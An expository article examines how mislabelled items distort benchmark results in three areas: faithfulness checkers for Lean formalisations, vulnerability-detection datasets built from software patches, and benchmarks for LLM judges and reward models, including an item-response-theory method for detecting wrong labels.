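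One problem from 1990, for example, asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The Lean version also assumes that none of the three denominators is zero. The assumptions are true of the solution and the theorem holds without them, but they spare the prover some work, so Ospanov and colleagues classed the statement as simplified. They labelled 169 of the 488 problems "simplified" or "excessively simplified", and found only 16 impossible to prove as written. They also corrected texts that were incomplete or differed from the original competition problem.

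The studies may not have examined the same files either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify which one.

Their own survey covered five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards, such as division with no condition ruling out a zero divisor. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty. Neither number is an error rate, because many of the warnings are harmless and the same problem can appear in several versions. More than half of the 398 also come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, which enters many of its statements as axioms that a prover could simply cite.

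The certified count is still useful as a lower limit on the number of defects. In the original ProofNet, the programs certified five defects in 371 statements, or 1.3%, where Chen and colleagues' experts found errors in 38.5%. A program can show that a statement is false or empty, but it passes a true statement about the wrong polynomial. The programs also certified eight defects in each of Ospanov and colleagues' two corrected versions of miniF2F, so a careful manual audit had also missed some.

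### Judges on ConsistencyCheck

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges on ConsistencyCheck. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' judgments on 85.8% of the statements. It accepted 96.9% of the statements the experts judged faithful but, if *Sage*'s count of the labels is right, rejected only about two-thirds of the unfaithful ones.

Newer systems have not scored far above that figure. The checker in *Sage* scored 85.7% on ConsistencyCheck in 2026 and 88.8% on a similar set, ProofNetVerif. In *ProofPatch* (2026), an LLM judge scored 84.5% on a mixed collection that included ProofNetVerif, but results differed widely between its parts. About 90% of the ProofNetVerif statements it flagged as unfaithful were also labelled unfaithful. On graduate-level mathematics, it flagged 78 of 143 statements, of which only 40 were labelled unfaithful.

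These scores could mean that the task is hard for current models, that some of the labels are wrong, or that the models and the experts apply different definitions of faithfulness. The next study made this last possibility explicit.

### How Fyan compares a statement with its text

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, describe a system that translates whole mathematical documents into Lean and proves the theorems in order, so that later proofs can build on earlier ones. Before the system tries to prove a statement, a checker compares it with the text. This checker, which we will call Fyan after the whole system, works in four steps:

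1. A language model breaks the text into its logical parts, with a quotation for each, before it has seen any Lean. A second call to the model reviews the result.
2. Ordinary code extracts the same kinds of parts from the Lean statement: the objects it is about, the assumptions and the conclusions.
3. The language model pairs the parts and describes how the two sides of each pair are related.
4. Code checks that the record is complete and gives each pair a grade from 0 to 3. The lowest grade becomes the grade of the whole statement.

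Grade 3 means that the two sides are the same. Grade 2 means that they differ only by a routine conversion from a fixed list, such as a percentage written as a fraction of 100. Grade 1 means that there is a real change, but the original theorem can still be recovered. Dropping an assumption usually gets grade 1, because a theorem that needs fewer assumptions is stronger. Dropping part of the conclusion gets grade 0, because the original can't be recovered. Any pair the model can't resolve also gets grade 0. By default, Fyan accepts only grades 2 and 3.

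The procedure can catch slips that a reader skims over. One miniF2F problem has an arithmetic series whose first five terms add up to 70. In the Lean version, a misplaced bracket leaves part of each term outside the sum, so the equation imposes a different condition. A judge that read the whole statement at once accepted it, but Fyan rejected it and identified the faulty assumption.

That judge, the *direct judge*, was the study's baseline. It received the text and the Lean statement in a single call and was instructed to require that both have the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, with nothing added, missing, weaker or stronger. Both checkers ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only backbone model in the study.

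### From 23 items behind to 19 ahead

Zhao and colleagues drew 300 statements from ConsistencyCheck, 150 that the experts had labeled consistent with the text and 150 that they had labeled inconsistent, and scored both checkers against those labels. They then re-examined all 300 statements under their own criterion, which counts a statement as consistent only if it restates the text, apart from conversions that a reader "sees at a glance". They changed 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels to "inconsistent" and left all 150 "inconsistent" labels unchanged.

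| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, accuracy | 0.883 | 0.750 |
| Fyan, accuracy | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Direct judge, inconsistent statements missed | 27 | 75 |
| Fyan, inconsistent statements missed | 19 | 46 |
| Direct judge, false alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Fyan, false alarms | 39 | 10 |

Under the original labels, the direct judge was right about 265 statements and Fyan about 242. Under the new labels, Fyan led 244 to 225. Fyan's score hardly changed because it had rejected 29 of the 56 relabelled statements and accepted 27. The direct judge had accepted 48 of them, and the new labels made those verdicts wrong.

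Zhao and colleagues sorted the 56 statements into three groups. They judged 36 equivalent to the text, but only by an argument that a reader would have to work out. Another 12 relied on a reading or an assumption that the text doesn't state. The remaining 8 were not equivalent to the text.

Those 8 plain errors cannot explain the reversal. Correcting a label changes the gap between two checkers only if they gave different verdicts. The gap then changes by two, because one checker loses a correct answer and the other gains one. Correcting 8 labels can therefore change the gap by at most 16. The direct judge led by 23, so it would still lead by at least 7.

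Adding the 12 statements with unstated assumptions raises the limit to 40, which would be enough for a reversal in principle. The paper doesn't give the checkers' verdicts for each group, so the last column of the table is a rough estimate. All 56 changes together moved the gap by 42, an average of 0.75 per statement, and we assumed that this average held in every group.

| Labels changed | Largest possible shift | Direct judge's lead, at the average shift |
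|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 |
| The 8 plain errors | 16 | 17 |
| Those and the 12 with unstated assumptions | 40 | 8 |
| All 56 | 112 | −19 |

On this estimate, Fyan overtakes the direct judge only once the 36 equivalent statements count as inconsistent.

Almost any relabelling in this direction would have helped Fyan against the direct judge, because Fyan rejects more statements. Of the 150 statements that the experts called consistent, Fyan had rejected 39 and the direct judge had rejected 8. If someone had picked 56 of those 150 at random and relabelled them as inconsistent, Fyan would have rejected about 14.6 of them on average, and the direct judge about 3. The gap in correct verdicts would then have moved by about 23, enough to erase the direct judge's lead even if the new labels were no better than the old ones.

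The actual shift was nearly twice as large, and the excess does count in Fyan's favour. Fyan rejected 52% of the relabelled statements but only 11% of the 94 that kept the label "consistent", so it was detecting much of what the new criterion requires. The direct judge rejected 14% and 0% respectively, so it was detecting less.

### Correcting a label and changing the definition

Whether the 56 original labels were errors depends on ConsistencyCheck's rule, which told annotators to mark a statement correct if it faithfully captured the meaning of the problem and incorrect if they found any discrepancy in meaning. The 8 statements that aren't equivalent to their texts are incorrect under this rule. In one, the text is about two permutations (rearrangements of a set) that move no element in common and cancel each other out. The Lean version requires instead that every element be moved by exactly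 one of the two. No two permutations that cancel out can do this, so the Lean theorem is true only because nothing meets its conditions.

The 12 statements with unstated assumptions are better described as ambiguous. One exercise is to show that normal operators on a complex inner-product space always have square roots. The Lean version adds the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the exercise doesn't mention but its textbook assumes throughout. The experts read the condition into the text and accepted the statement. Zhao and colleagues rejected it because they held that a condition absent from the text must not be assumed. Someone who wanted to formalise the textbook would accept the statement, but someone who had only the exercise could reasonably reject it.

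The experts probably labeled the 36 equivalent statements correctly under their own rule. Chen and colleagues' annotators said they rejected the exercise with √11 because the discrepancies made the Lean version mathematically inequivalent to the original, which suggests they were testing for equivalence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is stricter than the benchmark's, but they call the result the "verified labels", which sounds like a correction even though it reflects a change of definition for 36 of the 56 statements.

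Zhao and colleagues have a serious argument that the stricter definition is an improvement. Any two theorems that Lean can prove are logically equivalent, because Lean can prove either one without using the other. A rule that accepts every equivalent statement would therefore let an easy theorem stand in for a hard one. The rule needs a limit on how much argument may connect the Lean statement to the text, and Zhao and colleagues see no unambiguous place to set it, so they accept only evident agreement. When agreement is not evident, Fyan either sends the statement back for repair or requires a *bridge*, a Lean proof that the statement implies a more literal version of the text.

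"At a glance" also limits how much argument a reader may need to see that two versions are equivalent, and readers will set that limit differently. A 2013 competition problem gives ten numbers, where a fixed rule determines the third and each later number from those before it. The Lean version has an infinite sequence that follows the rule throughout. Any ten numbers that follow the rule can be extended to such a sequence, so the two versions are equivalent. Some mathematicians would see that immediately, but others would want a line of proof. The limit is also hard to apply in Fyan. In all 46 of the inconsistent statements it missed under the new labels, it had classed a difference as one of its routine conversions.

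Other papers use different rules. The judge's instructions in *MathForm* (2026) require a translation to be faithful, accurate and logically equivalent, which many of the 36 statements might satisfy. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) requires similar meaning as well as logical implication, which is closer to Zhao and colleagues' position. A checker built for one of these rules will lose points on a benchmark labelled under another. A checker that applied Zhao and colleagues' rule perfectly would score 0.813 against the original labels, below the direct judge's 0.883, because it would disagree with 56 of them.

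A label with only two values hides such differences. Of the 300 statements, Fyan gave grade 1 to 51, of which the experts had called 18 consistent and 33 inconsistent. Some recent work allows more than two answers. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) presents a benchmark that labels links between pieces of text and pieces of Lean, and includes items that can't be decided. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) lets judges answer "uncertain" when the context is missing, an option that would suit the exercise about normal operators.

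### When authors relabel the test of their own system

Zhao and colleagues built one of the two checkers, chose the new criterion and made the final decision on every new label. They took some precautions, including re-examining all 300 statements, which avoided the bias of auditing only disagreements. Claude Opus 5.5, which comes from a different developer than the model inside the checkers, sorted the statements first. They gave it the text and the Lean but not the original label or either checker's verdict. They also published the scores on both sets of labels and the size of each group, which the calculation above requires.

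The precautions cover only part of the process. The authors then confirmed the class of every statement, and the paper doesn't report whether they knew the checkers' verdicts when they did so or how often they overruled Claude. No outside mathematician labelled a sample, so the paper has no measure of how far others would agree about what is visible at a glance.

Blinding also can't help with the choice of criterion, which matters most here. Fyan's instructions define one of its routine conversions as a difference that an undergraduate who knows the concepts "sees at a glance", the same phrase as in the relabelling criterion. Fyan also had the full list of conversions that don't count as differences, while the direct judge had only one sentence. Zhao and colleagues reply that this sentence already required the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, so the direct judge broke its instructions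 when it accepted 48 of the 56 statements. Their reply is fair for the 8 errors and for assumptions that appear only in the Lean. It is less clearly fair for a statement that is equivalent to the text, since such a statement is neither weaker nor stronger. Giving the direct judge Fyan's list would have made the comparison better, because it would have separated the effect of the step-by-step procedure from the effect of having the rule.

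The order of events also matters. Zhao and colleagues write that they fixed one standard before judging any statement, but they don't say whether they had already seen the scores on the original labels when they decided to relabel. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), another study of formalisation, does disclose that the researchers finalised their judge's instructions after measuring its agreement with people, so the agreement rates may be too favourable.

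The paper also reports a significance test only for the result that favours Fyan. The two checkers disagreed on 67 statements. Under the new labels, Fyan was right on 43 of these and the direct judge on 24, and the paper reports that a split this uneven would arise by chance with probability 0.027 if the checkers were equally good. Under the original labels, the split was 45 to 22 in the direct judge's favour, for which the same test gives a probability of about 0.007. The evidence that the direct judge was better under the original labels is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that Fyan was better under the new ones.

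### Recall as the first measure

Zhao and colleagues base their main claim on recall on inconsistent statements, not on accuracy. Fyan had the higher recall under both sets of labels, 0.873 against 0.820 with the original labels and 0.777 against 0.636 with the new ones. The recall figures in *ReForm* fit that paper's other numbers only if they measure recall on consistent statements, so the two papers' recall figures are not comparable.

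They prefer recall because of how they use the checker. If Fyan wrongly rejects a statement, the system translates the text again, which takes a little time. If Fyan wrongly accepts one, the system proves the altered theorem, later proofs build on it, and no later step checks the statement again. For a library of connected proofs, the second mistake is clearly worse.

How much worse a missed error must be than a false alarm to justify using Fyan depends on the labels. On the original ones, Fyan caught 8 more inconsistent statements than the direct judge and raised 31 more false alarms. It was the better choice only if one missed error does more harm than about four false alarms, before counting Fyan's price, which was about 21 times higher per statement. Many people who maintain a library of proofs would accept that exchange. Someone who uses a checker to compare autoformalisers might not,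 because false alarms distort the autoformalisers' scores as much as missed errors do.

A checker can also raise its recall by rejecting more, and one that rejected everything would have a recall of 1. Part of Fyan's lead on the original labels arose in a similar way. In 10 of the 300 runs, the model failed three times to produce a valid record, and the system counted the statement as rejected. The experts judged seven of those 10 statements inconsistent. If failed runs counted as acceptances, Fyan's recall would be 0.827, and it would have caught one more inconsistent statement than the direct judge, with 28 more false alarms. Rejecting after a failure is sensible in a system that can try again, but it doesn't show that Fyan detected what was wrong with those seven statements.

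## Vulnerability detectors: labels inferred from software patches

Experts read every statement in ConsistencyCheck before labelling it. Most labels for vulnerability detectors come instead from programs that apply a simple rule to software patches.

A vulnerability detector is a checker that decides whether code contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. It usually judges one function (a named block of code that does one job) at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues on machine-learning detectors and found that 88% defined the task this way. Labelling functions by hand is slow (two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions), so the builders of large datasets infer the labels.

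### How a patch becomes a label

When developers fix a flaw, they record the code change as a *commit*. Publicly known flaws get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, which often links to the commit. Dataset builders collect these commits and label the old version of every changed function "vulnerable". They label the new versions and the functions the commit didn't change "not vulnerable".

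Suppose an image viewer has a function, copy_title, that copies a picture's title into a 64-byte space in memory without checking its length, so a long title overwrites whatever comes next. A developer adds a length check to copy_title, along with a new input for the size of the space, and edits load_image, which calls copy_title, to supply that input. In the same commit, the developer corrects a spelling mistake in print_help. If a dataset labels every function changed in the commit as vulnerable, the labels for load_image and print_help are wrong.

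A detector that flags only copy_title classifies all three functions correctly, but against these labels its recall is one third and its F1 score is 0.5. A detector that flags all three gets a perfect score.

### From BigVul to PrimeVul

*A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced BigVul, which covers 3,754 vulnerabilities from the CVE database and the linked code of 348 projects. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied the same labelling rule to commits from two websites that track security issues and obtained 18,945 vulnerable functions. The DiverseVul dataset is separate from BigVul, but the paper's experiments combined the two with other datasets.

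PrimeVul does merge the two. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, pooled the commits from BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar datasets, CrossVul and CVEfixes. They then replaced the old labelling rule with two narrower ones:

- **OneFunc** labels a function vulnerable only if it is the only function that the commit changed.
- **NVDCheck** uses the descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database. It labels a function vulnerable if the description names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

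OneFunc would ignore the image viewer's commit because it changed three functions. NVDCheck would keep copy_title if the description named it and leave out the other two. Both rules remove most of the functions that developers changed only in passing. OneFunc can still mislabel a function if the commit wasn't a security fix. The rules also discard many commits, and PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, far fewer than DiverseVul alone.

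Early audits of these labels relied on small samples. In 2023, Chen and colleagues judged 60% of 50 DiverseVul labels correct, but only 25% of BigVul labels, apparently from a sample of 32. Risse and colleagues later upheld 65 of 100 labels from DiverseVul and 39 of 100 from BigVul. Of the 61 wrong BigVul labels, 29 belonged to functions changed only to accommodate the fix, like load_image, and 19 to functions with unrelated changes, like print_help. The other 13 came from commits that didn't fix a security flaw. Ding and colleagues rated their own PrimeVul labels 86% accurate under OneFunc and 92% under NVDCheck.

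Some of the disagreement about BigVul comes from definitions. Chen and colleagues counted a label as wrong if the flaw was spread over several functions. If they had accepted those labels, their figure would have been about 41%, close to Risse and colleagues' 39%.

PrimeVul became known for a sharp drop in scores. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul, and it had an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul but 0.03 on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 0.18. Better labels were only one of the differences between the datasets. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions, while PrimeVul has no such copies. PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, and its test set contains only the newest commits.

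### Testing labels by running the code

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, audited every function labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, 35,849 in all, by trying to trigger the flaws. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, did the work at a total cost of about $60,000, or less than $2 per label. For each function, the agent went through five steps:

1. It rebuilt the program as it was just before and just after the patch.
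2. It read the patch, worked out what the flaw might be, and chose a tool that could detect the resulting failure.
3. It ran the old version with inputs meant to trigger the flaw, and revised them when they failed.
4. It ran the same input on both versions and compared the results.
5. It saved the code, inputs and logs so that other people could repeat the experiment.

The agent then applied written rules to the evidence. It confirmed a label if an experiment produced a real defect and traced it to the labelled function. Correcting a label to "not vulnerable" required more, because a failed attack may only mean the agent tried the wrong input. The evidence had to pass seven checks, such as whether the disputed line ran and whether the tool could have detected the suspected flaw. The agent also had to explain from the source code why the function was not at fault.

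One commit to the compression library Zstandard resembles the image viewer example. It changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but in three of them the developers only added debugging messages. When the agent compressed data into a buffer that was slightly too small, the old version of the fourth function, ZSTD_buildCTable, wrote one byte past the end, while the new version returned an error. The changed lines in the other three functions ran without causing a fault, so the agent confirmed one label and corrected three.

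The outcomes differed greatly between the datasets:

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| No usable experiment | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |
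| All | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

PrimeVul's two rules evidently work well. If every label the agent confirmed is correct, at least 92% of PrimeVul's labels are correct, and up to 99% are if all the unresolved ones are correct too. The same calculation gives 40% to 57% for BigVul and 56% to 89% for DiverseVul. DiverseVul's range is wide because the agent could not settle a third of its labels.

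Zhang and Chen left all 8,520 unresolved functions out of the corrected datasets. These include the 539 for which the agent never got a usable result, for example because it could not rebuild an old program. Leaving them out is more honest than guessing their labels, but it probably makes the corrected datasets less representative. Flaws that depend on special hardware or precise timing are harder to trigger, so more of them are likely to be missing.

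Zhang and Chen's audit also did not test the functions that the datasets label "not vulnerable", which make up 97% of the corrected release. They did find, however, that of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in at least one of the three datasets, 2,707 also appeared with the label "not vulnerable".

### How reliable the agent's decisions were

Two authors reviewed 581 random decisions without seeing what the agent had decided. They supported 273 of 300 confirmations and 272 of 281 corrections. Support ranged across datasets from 90% to 92% for confirmations and from 93% to 99% for corrections. Of the other 36 decisions, they contradicted 12 and found too little evidence for 24. Zhang and Chen removed those 36 functions from the corrected datasets, but similar cases must remain among the unreviewed labels. At the sampled rates, roughly 1,900 of the 20,510 confirmations would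 lack adequate support.

The reviewers worked from the agent's own experiments, so they could spot a faulty experiment but were less likely to notice a flaw the agent hadn't tested for. The high rate of support for corrections therefore doesn't show that 97% of those functions are safe, as Zhang and Chen acknowledge.

Comparing the agent with earlier human audits provides a more independent check. The agent reached a decision on 92 of the BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues had labelled, and agreed with their labels on 71 (Cohen's kappa 0.55). Risse and colleagues' labels also had a kappa of 0.55 with a 2023 human audit by Croft, Babar and Kholoosi. The agent's kappa with that 2023 audit was lower, at 0.36.

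Most of the disagreement with Risse and colleagues comes from different definitions of "vulnerable". In 17 of the 21 disputed cases, the agent confirmed the "vulnerable" label of a function that Risse and colleagues had called secure. They had asked whether the function was the source of the flaw that the patch fixed, while Zhang and Chen's rule accepts any real defect in the function, even one that the patch didn't fix. Both verdicts can be right, but the confirmed labels then have a broader meaning than the original ones. If a defect survives the patch, the patched version can also keep its "not vulnerable" label.

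### What the corrected labels did to F1

Zhang and Chen tested five detectors. Two, CodeT5 and LineVul, are language models fine-tuned to classify code. LineVul is based on CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, so it counts as LLM-based only in a loose sense. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term that way because it has no formal definition. The other three detectors, DeepDFA, Devign and ReVeal, analyse code as a graph. None of the five resembles a current LLM, so we can't tell from the experiment how much label errors distort the scores of current models.

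The table gives each detector's F1 with the original labels, the same trained model's F1 against the corrected labels, and its F1 after retraining on the corrected labels.

| Detector | BigVul: original | Corrected | Retrained | DiverseVul: original | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.884 | 0.610 | 0.705 | 0.324 | 0.239 | 0.223 |
| LineVul | 0.855 | 0.594 | 0.665 | 0.315 | 0.226 | 0.247 |
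| DeepDFA | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.646 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.222 |
| Devign | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| ReVeal | 0.334 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.195 |

F1 fell for every detector on both datasets, but for different reasons. On BigVul, the two language models had learned to flag many functions that were never vulnerable, which are false alarms under the corrected labels. Zhang and Chen also scored the detectors without the relabelled functions in the test set. CodeT5's F1 was then 0.817, so those functions account for about three-quarters of its fall.

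On DiverseVul, the relabelled functions account for at most 0.005 of any detector's fall in F1. Most of the fall probably comes from having fewer vulnerable functions to find, since the audit confirmed only 55.7% of the functions labelled vulnerable and dropped most of the rest as undecided. When vulnerable functions become rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, even if the detector behaves as before. For LineVul, this effect alone would lower precision from 0.259 to 0.163, which matches its measured precision with the relabelled functions left out. AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable functions above the others and doesn't depend on how common each class is, rose slightly for all five detectors. The lower F1 scores on DiverseVul are therefore weak evidence that the old labels made the detectors look better than they were.

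Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, all except ReVeal on BigVul and CodeT5 on DiverseVul. On BigVul, however, the gains came from rejecting the relabelled functions. When those functions were left out of the test, retraining helped only DeepDFA, and LineVul's F1 fell from 0.785 to 0.715 because it missed more of the real vulnerabilities. On DiverseVul, the gains persisted when the relabelled functions were left out. Zhang and Chen trained each detector only once per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

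### Judging a function without its surrounding code

Even a correct label can be a poor test if the function alone doesn't contain the answer. If load_image already rejected long titles, copy_title would be harmless without a length check, but a detector couldn't determine that from copy_title alone. This threatens construct validity because the label describes the function as part of its program, while the detector classifies it in isolation. Zhang and Chen can settle the label by running the surrounding code, but they didn't give that code to the detectors they tested.

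To measure how common the problem is, Risse and colleagues examined the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and a third dataset. They found that a reader could not identify the flaw in any of them from the function's own code. One function, for example, divides by a number that its caller supplies. It crashes if the number is zero, but every caller might already rule that out. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled "not vulnerable", and for 82 of them they could describe a program in which the function would be vulnerable.

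A more recent estimate, from *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 examined 138 vulnerable functions and judged that 99 of them (71.7%) needed evidence from elsewhere in the program. The model also received a summary of each defect, which may have made some flaws look more obvious than they would to a detector. Even so, the result suggests that "all of them" is too strong as a general rule.

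It is also reasonable to judge functions alone, because a detector can be useful without being certain. A function that divides by an unchecked number deserves more attention than one that does no arithmetic, and a tool that ranked functions by suspicion could save a reviewer time. Risse and colleagues' 82 functions show that a dangerous context is possible, but they don't show that one is likely. However, a benchmark for this purpose should test how well detectors rank functions, and a high score would be evidence that they can spot suspicious code, which is a weaker claim than that they can detect vulnerabilities.

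A detector may also score high by using superficial features of the code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring word order, and it reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 0.96. The same method did poorly on DiverseVul, with 0.11 against 0.48. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.203 on PrimeVul using 23 simple measurements, such as the number of loops. The best of the five code models it tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had 0.207.

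PrimeVul includes a test that makes such shortcuts less useful. It pairs each vulnerable function with its nearly identical patched version, and a detector succeeds on a pair only if it judges both functions correctly. Coin flips would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in Li and colleagues' comparison, succeeded on 27.3%. Their own system, which can look up related code elsewhere in the program, reached 37.8% with a much smaller model. The low scores matter because PrimeVul has become the standard benchmark for LLM-based detectors, as Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*.

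The pairs still don't supply the missing context. OneFunc ensures that the fix was confined to one function, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that the reason for the fix may lie outside that function. *VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, where a function uses a helper's result without checking that it exists. Seeing that the result can be missing requires the code of both the helper and a function the helper calls. Without that code, the small model Qwen3-4B consistently judged such functions safe.

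*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* reports that adding surrounding code to the prompt is not enough by itself. A yes-or-no verdict can also be right by accident. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes models that gave the correct label but identified irrelevant lines as the cause.

Böhme has since helped develop an alternative that grades explanations instead of labels. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) presents Creed, which reads a function and reports the conditions under which it would be vulnerable. For a function that cancels payments, Creed reported that any user of the same site could cancel someone else's payment. A finding counts as correct if its cause and conditions match the CVE description and the patch. Creed correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities, and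 produced 7.9 findings for each match. Liu and Böhme could not calculate precision automatically, because many of the other findings looked reasonable to them and a patch can't show whether a function has flaws besides the one the developers fixed.

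## Benchmarks for LLM judges: errors copied from older datasets

Unlike PrimeVul, benchmarks for LLM judges often keep the labels of the older datasets they draw on, including the wrong ones.

An LLM judge compares several answers to a prompt and picks the best. Some judges are ordinary language models with instructions. Others are *reward models*, which give each answer a numerical score. Developers use those scores to train language models to give better answers.

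### How four benchmarks test a judge

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. The model scores the two answers separately and passes an item if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

RewardBench took nearly all its material, and much of the basis for its labels, from older datasets. In the easiest chat items, the chosen answer came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Other chat pairs came from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had rated answers from 1 to 10. The hard pairs among these match an answer rated 7 or 8 with one rated 5 or 6. Code items pair a working program with a buggy version from HumanEvalPack. Lambert and colleagues report that people verified the pairs.

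*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style. Its prompts come from existing datasets, including HumanEvalPack and the competition problems in MATH, and GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. In the chat section, the rejected answer is the chosen one with a factual error added. Every answer has a short, a detailed and a formatted version. Comparing each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one produces nine test items from one label, so a wrong label can count nine times.

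*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with known answers instead of human preferences, because people often misjudge answers to difficult questions. The questions come from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (university-level multiple choice), LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times. A program graded the answers against the original key, GPT-4o-mini graded them again, and the researchers dropped answers on which the two disagreed. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for the same question, which produced 350 pairs. A judge sees each pair in both orders and fails if its two verdicts contradict each other.

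*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) relies less on old data. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Most items have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. The new prompts needed labels, and the labeling method varied by section. For factuality, two language models judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept only the answers on which the models agreed. Programs checked whether answers obeyed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In the Focus section, a model answered an altered version of the prompt, and that answer was automatically labeled as rejected. The researchers checked this method by hand but did not check every item it produced.

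Data reuse is common well beyond judge benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 7.7% took all their tasks from another benchmark. The paper also gives a figure of 38.2%, which it describes in one place as covering human exams and other existing sources, and in another as covering previous benchmarks and exams together. The second description can't be right if 42.6% reused data from benchmarks alone. The paper recommends that anyone who reuses a dataset report its known weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.

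### Finding wrong labels from the answers of 114 models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in these four benchmarks and in three sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items. Land is also a co-author of RewardBench 2.

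Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each student and the properties of each question at the same time. Land and Bikel treated the models as the students and used a version with four parameters per item:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

- **P** is the probability that a model picks the recorded answer.
- **θ** is the model's ability, on a scale where the 114 models average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.
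- **b** is the item's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply P changes around b.
- **c** is the value P approaches for very weak models, often because they guess.
- **d** is the value P approaches for very strong models.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

On a correctly labelled item, even a hard one, strong enough models nearly always pick the recorded answer, so d is close to 1. On a mislabelled item, they pick a different answer, so d is close to 0. With d = 1, P rises from c towards 1 as ability increases, but with d = 0 the formula becomes P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls from c towards 0.

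Suppose a benchmark asks when the bridge from the earlier example will reopen. The recorded answer is a long, polished paragraph that gives the date as "in May". The rejected answer is one line, "In May, if inspectors find no new cracks". Weak models tend to pick the longer answer, while stronger models detect the missing condition. If c = 0.7, a = 2, b = 0 and d = 0, a model with an ability of −1.5 picks the recorded answer 67% of the time, an average model 35% of the time, and a model with an ability of 1.5 only 3% of the time. If a curve isn't allowed to fall as ability increases, its best fit to this pattern is a flat line at about 35%.

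Land and Bikel's indicator compares the two curves. For each item, they fit a, b and c once with d = 0 and once with d = 1, and calculate

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve predicts the models' actual answers. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better. With equal numbers of models at the three ability levels, the bridge item would have a Δℓ of about 0.17. A real RewardBench item about business etiquette in Japan has 0.158. Its recorded answer includes the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

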